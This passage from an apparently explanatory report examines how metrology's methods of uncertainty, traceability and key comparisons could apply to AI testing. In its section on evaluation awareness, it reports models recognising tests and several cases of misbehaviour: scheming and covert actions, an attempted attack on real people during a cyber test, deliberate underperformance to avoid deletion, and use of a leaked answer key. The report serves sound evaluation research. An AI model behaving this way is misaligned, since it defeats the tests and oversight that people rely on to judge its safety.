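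Singapore and South Korea's experiment shows why a second laboratory is useful, but also how a government could bias a comparison. If only one of them had tested Model B, nobody would have known that its success rate could change by 23 points with the setup. The two institutes were friendly and had no stake in the result. A government that did have a stake could use the setup that gave 58% for its own company's model and the one that gave 35% for a foreign rival's, and defend each choice on technical grounds. To prevent that, rival institutes would have to agree on the setup before either saw a score, perhaps down to how the simulated user talks to the agent.

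## Which parts of the metrology model work for AI?

Metrology institutes agree on a method before anyone sees a result, and AI institutes could adopt that rule straight away. Other parts of metrology are harder to copy because they rely on the object staying the same whoever measures it. Publishing an AI test can raise the scores of models trained afterwards, but the mass of a kilogram weight doesn't depend on whether the weighing protocol is public.

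### Unit, object and reference

AI testing has no agreed unit, so a score of 60% on one cyber test isn't equivalent to 60% on another. CAISI's points scale has steps of a fixed size, but the same model would get a different number of points on a different set of benchmarks. Testers can measure some things in existing units, such as the dollar cost of a successful attack on Zero Energy, but that cost may not apply to any other network.

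A unit also requires people to agree on what they are measuring, and for many AI qualities they don't. CAISI admits, in an article reprinted by Quality Digest, that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Makers of bias tests may not agree on what bias is, whereas the engineers who argued about the ohm agreed on what resistance was.

A stable object is easier to find. A frozen AI model is in one way better than a platinum cylinder, because every copy is identical and a digital fingerprint of the files can prove it. But the product people use may change. Zeuner and Couvreur, of the Swiss metrology institute METAS, warn in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (2025) that buyers can't assume an AI product will keep the properties it had when they bought it. They want testers to check for such changes as they would check an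 instrument for drift.

Results also go out of date when a better model appears. The last three kilogram comparisons were two or three years apart, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months. Standards committees are also slow. Zeuner and Couvreur note that in January 2025 the European committee working on AI conformity assessment expected to vote in July 2026.

In metrology, traceability is an unbroken chain of comparisons from, say, a shop's scales back to the definition of the kilogram. AI scores have no equivalent reference to trace back to. Zeuner and Couvreur suggest that for AI, traceability could mean tracing what caused a result to drift. That would be useful for explaining why a result changed, but it wouldn't show that the result was right before or after the change.

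Institutes could get closer to the original idea by keeping a frozen reference model and running it on every new test. If the reference model scored 50% on the old test and 30% on the new one, they would know the new test was harder. The choice of model would be arbitrary, as was the choice of the cylinder that defined the kilogram for 130 years.

### Stated uncertainty

Uncertainty is the part of metrology that has transferred best so far. NIST's *New Report* introduces a February 2026 statistical guide that separates two things a score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the testers could have asked.

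Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks ten times each. It succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest, so it scores about 60%. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard uncertainties are

$$u_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{nk}} \qquad u_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{b}{n} + \frac{w}{nk}}$$

Here *w* is the average variance between attempts at the same task, 0.15 in this example, and *b* is the variance between tasks, 0.09. The uncertainty is 1.2 points for these 100 tasks and 3.2 points for tasks of this kind in general. Doubling the number of attempts would cut the first uncertainty to 0.9 points but leave the second almost unchanged, so the testers would need more tasks to reduce it much.

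NIST applied its methods to 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy, which also covers similar questions. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring model might therefore gain nothing on slightly different questions. The models also averaged about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but their answers varied more when they were asked the same logic question repeatedly. Repeating questions would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more, while adding new questions would do more for the table score.

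These calculations leave out the tester's choice of instructions and software, which accounted for most of the gap between the British and American scores on SQuAD2.0. NIST's report on ARIA, a pilot programme for evaluating AI, still lists capturing measurement uncertainty and carrying it through to the final result as future work.

### Repetition and publication

Any institute with enough computing power can repeat a test on a downloadable model, as Singapore and South Korea did, but repeating one on a private model depends on the developer.

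Publishing a test in full can make it less useful. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, which made its scores harder to interpret. A tester can withhold the tasks and publish only the method, the scores and the uncertainty, but then outsiders can't spot mistakes in the tasks, such as the wrong file name that spoiled one of the Network's hacking puzzles.

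### When a model recognises the test

A model can recognise a private test without having seen its questions. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model. The classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones and correctly identified existing safety tests. This shows that the model's internal activity contained this information, but not that the information affected its behaviour.

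Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation. The model didn't necessarily believe this, but testers had very few cases that showed how it behaves when it doesn't suspect an evaluation.

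If models were just as suspicious in ordinary use, their behaviour in tests might still be a good guide. But Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on one coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. They define the evaluation differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

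where *P*<sub>T</sub> is how often a behaviour occurs under test conditions and *P*<sub>D</sub> how often it occurs in use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes, or covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, in 5% of tests. A regulator who allows up to 10% would approve it. If *ED* is −20 points, the model schemes 25% of the time in use and the regulator has made a serious mistake.

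Averaging more results can't reveal a gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose one model always behaves well in tests and never in use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator averages equal numbers of cases from tests and ordinary use, both models score 50%. Most evaluators are in a worse position because they have no cases from ordinary use.

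There is direct evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert actions but also made models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about it, covert actions increased. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to have depended on the models suspecting that they were being tested.

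Reading what a model writes won't reliably reveal whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has instead examined its models' internals. It found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

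The 43% and 96% figures aren't comparable because one counts awareness that affected a choice and the other counts suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. Evaluation awareness therefore needs an agreed definition as much as "bias" does.

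Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. But the model may be wrong to think it is in a simulation. During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes the situation is simulated.

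Some claims hold up despite these problems. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy whether or not it thought the network was real, so the test shows that it can. A failure would be harder to interpret because it could be deliberate. IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Claims about how often a model misbehaves are the most vulnerable, but regulators need them to decide whether a model is safe enough.

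Even successful results need checking. When Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, it found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues still count the result as showing what the model could do under those conditions. This reading is generous, because on the questions where it used the key, the model showed that it could find an answer key, which isn't what people use BrowseComp to measure.

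### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco in summer 2026, argued that AI tests aren't external to what they measure, because the same competitive pressures shape the models, the companies and the tests. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how others will judge them start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it.

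Normally somebody has to work out how to exploit a measure, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Gasser and colleagues think nobody has to do this for AI, because benchmark results feed into training and a model can learn to do well on tests without anyone telling it to.

AI models adapt to the tests used to measure them, but less directly than some people claim. A frozen model's weights don't change during a test, and a developer can't train a model on tasks that only the testing institute has seen. Most adaptation happens between one model and the next, and private tasks slow it down. The argument is stronger for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, because a frozen model may already have learned what tests tend to look like.

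Their examples also show how better measurement can help. Volkswagen's cheating came to light after researchers drove its cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the contractor had checked it with badly calibrated instruments and without an effective independent cross-check. Unlike the cars, the mirror didn't behave differently when tested, so a second laboratory with its own instruments could have caught the error. Metrology institutes routinely check each other's measurements in this way.

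Gasser and colleagues call measurement unstable, but not useless. They want regulators to use several measures instead of a single score and to check regularly whether test results still match what happens in use. They cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it, so regulators often have little to check the results against.

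They also want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that a benchmark expires unless someone revalidates it. That would have stopped the ministry from using Sluice long after every model could beat it. But it would also make new models harder to compare with old ones, unless testers ran both versions of a test on the same models for a while. Whoever revalidated a test would also have the power to retire it.

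### What metrology institutes are doing

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's metrology institute, makes the opposing case in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. NPL argues that such institutes know how to handle uncertainty and traceability, and can work with competing companies without a commercial interest in the result. It also acknowledges that rigorous work is slow, that the institutes have far less money and fewer staff than technology companies, and that most lack expertise in AI's social effects.

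NIST has made the most progress. In July 2026 it launched a programme called AITE. Outside organisations supply private datasets, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST keeps the data from the developers so they can't train on it, and plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't address the most dangerous abilities.

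NPL is at an earlier stage. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* lists a four-year government contract for a new centre at NPL, starting in April 2026. In September, NPL was still asking for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to take on first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The programme for the centre's launch on 10 November included a talk on AI measurement protocols in action (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*).

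The BIPM's work on AI has mostly been groundwork. BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists four meetings between November 2025 and June 2026. The group's tasks include writing a common vocabulary for metrologists and AI researchers and advising on uncertainty and traceability. As of April 2026, the group had not published its overview of AI regulation, according to *Examples of international activities* (2026) from OIML, the international body for legal metrology. BIPM's *Metrology in the Digital Age* describes its other digital work, much of which concerns data quality and machine-readable calibration certificates.

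Traceability may transfer most easily to data, because a blood test or scan used to train a medical AI can be linked to physical units. Germany's metrology institute has developed a framework for assessing medical training and test data and presented it at a BIPM symposium (BIPM (2025)). Even with good data, the finished model could still give unsafe advice.

The Swiss scheme covers the whole system. Zeuner and Couvreur divide the scheme into 15 steps, which examine the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence at each of five stages from design to disposal. But manufacturers can specify how they interpret the properties that inspectors check, so a company could earn a certificate for "fairness" by its own definition. The scheme was still under development in September 2025.

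None of these projects is a key comparison of AI models.

### A small key comparison for AI

Suppose institutes A, B and C belong to governments that don't fully trust each other. They choose a downloadable model and check that their copies have the same digital fingerprint. Then they jointly write 100 tasks in which the model must repair a flaw in a program. A repair counts if the program passes a fixed set of checks, so the institutes don't need an AI judge or an agreed definition of "harm". Because they write the tasks after choosing the model, leaked tasks can't improve its score.

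Before testing, the institutes publish the scoring rule and the method for calculating the reference value. Each institute runs every task ten times with shared software, then ten times with its own software and instructions. It sends its results, their uncertainty and full records to a coordinator before seeing the other institutes' results. The records cover the items Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend, including the model version, settings, tools and any excluded runs. The coordinator follows metrology's rules for odd results and withdrawals.

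The scores might look like this:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | 60 | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Own software | 62 | 60 | 46 | 56 |

If each score has the 1.2-point uncertainty from the earlier example, the key comparison formulas allow a difference of 2 points from the average. All three institutes pass when they share software and fail when each uses its own, so the disagreement comes from how they set up the test.

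The standard deviation of the three scores in the second row is about 9 points, roughly seven times the uncertainty of 1.2 points that the institutes stated. Until they find the cause, they should include this spread in the uncertainty of any similar result from their own software. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, but it reflects the uncertainty much better than the stated figure does.

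In a final round, the institutes would disguise the tasks as ordinary requests from a software company and publish the difference in scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest checking the disguise by asking people to guess which versions are tests. A model might still notice clues that people miss, so a small difference in scores wouldn't prove that it behaves the same way in use.

The exercise would show how closely three institutes can agree when they measure one narrow ability, and how much their methods affect the score. These findings would stay useful after the model was obsolete because they would mainly be about the institutes, just as a kilogram comparison mainly tests the laboratories. A government could then rely on another country's result for a similar test, knowing roughly how large the error might be.

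Agreement between the three institutes wouldn't show that the tasks predict how well the model repairs real software, or that the model is safe. All three could get the same wrong answer if the model recognised the test each time. The comparison also couldn't settle what score should worry a government.

Extending it to the most capable private models would be difficult, because a developer is unlikely to hand a model's files to a rival state's institute. The developer could let all three institutes test the model on its own servers, but they would then have to trust the developer to give each of them the same model.
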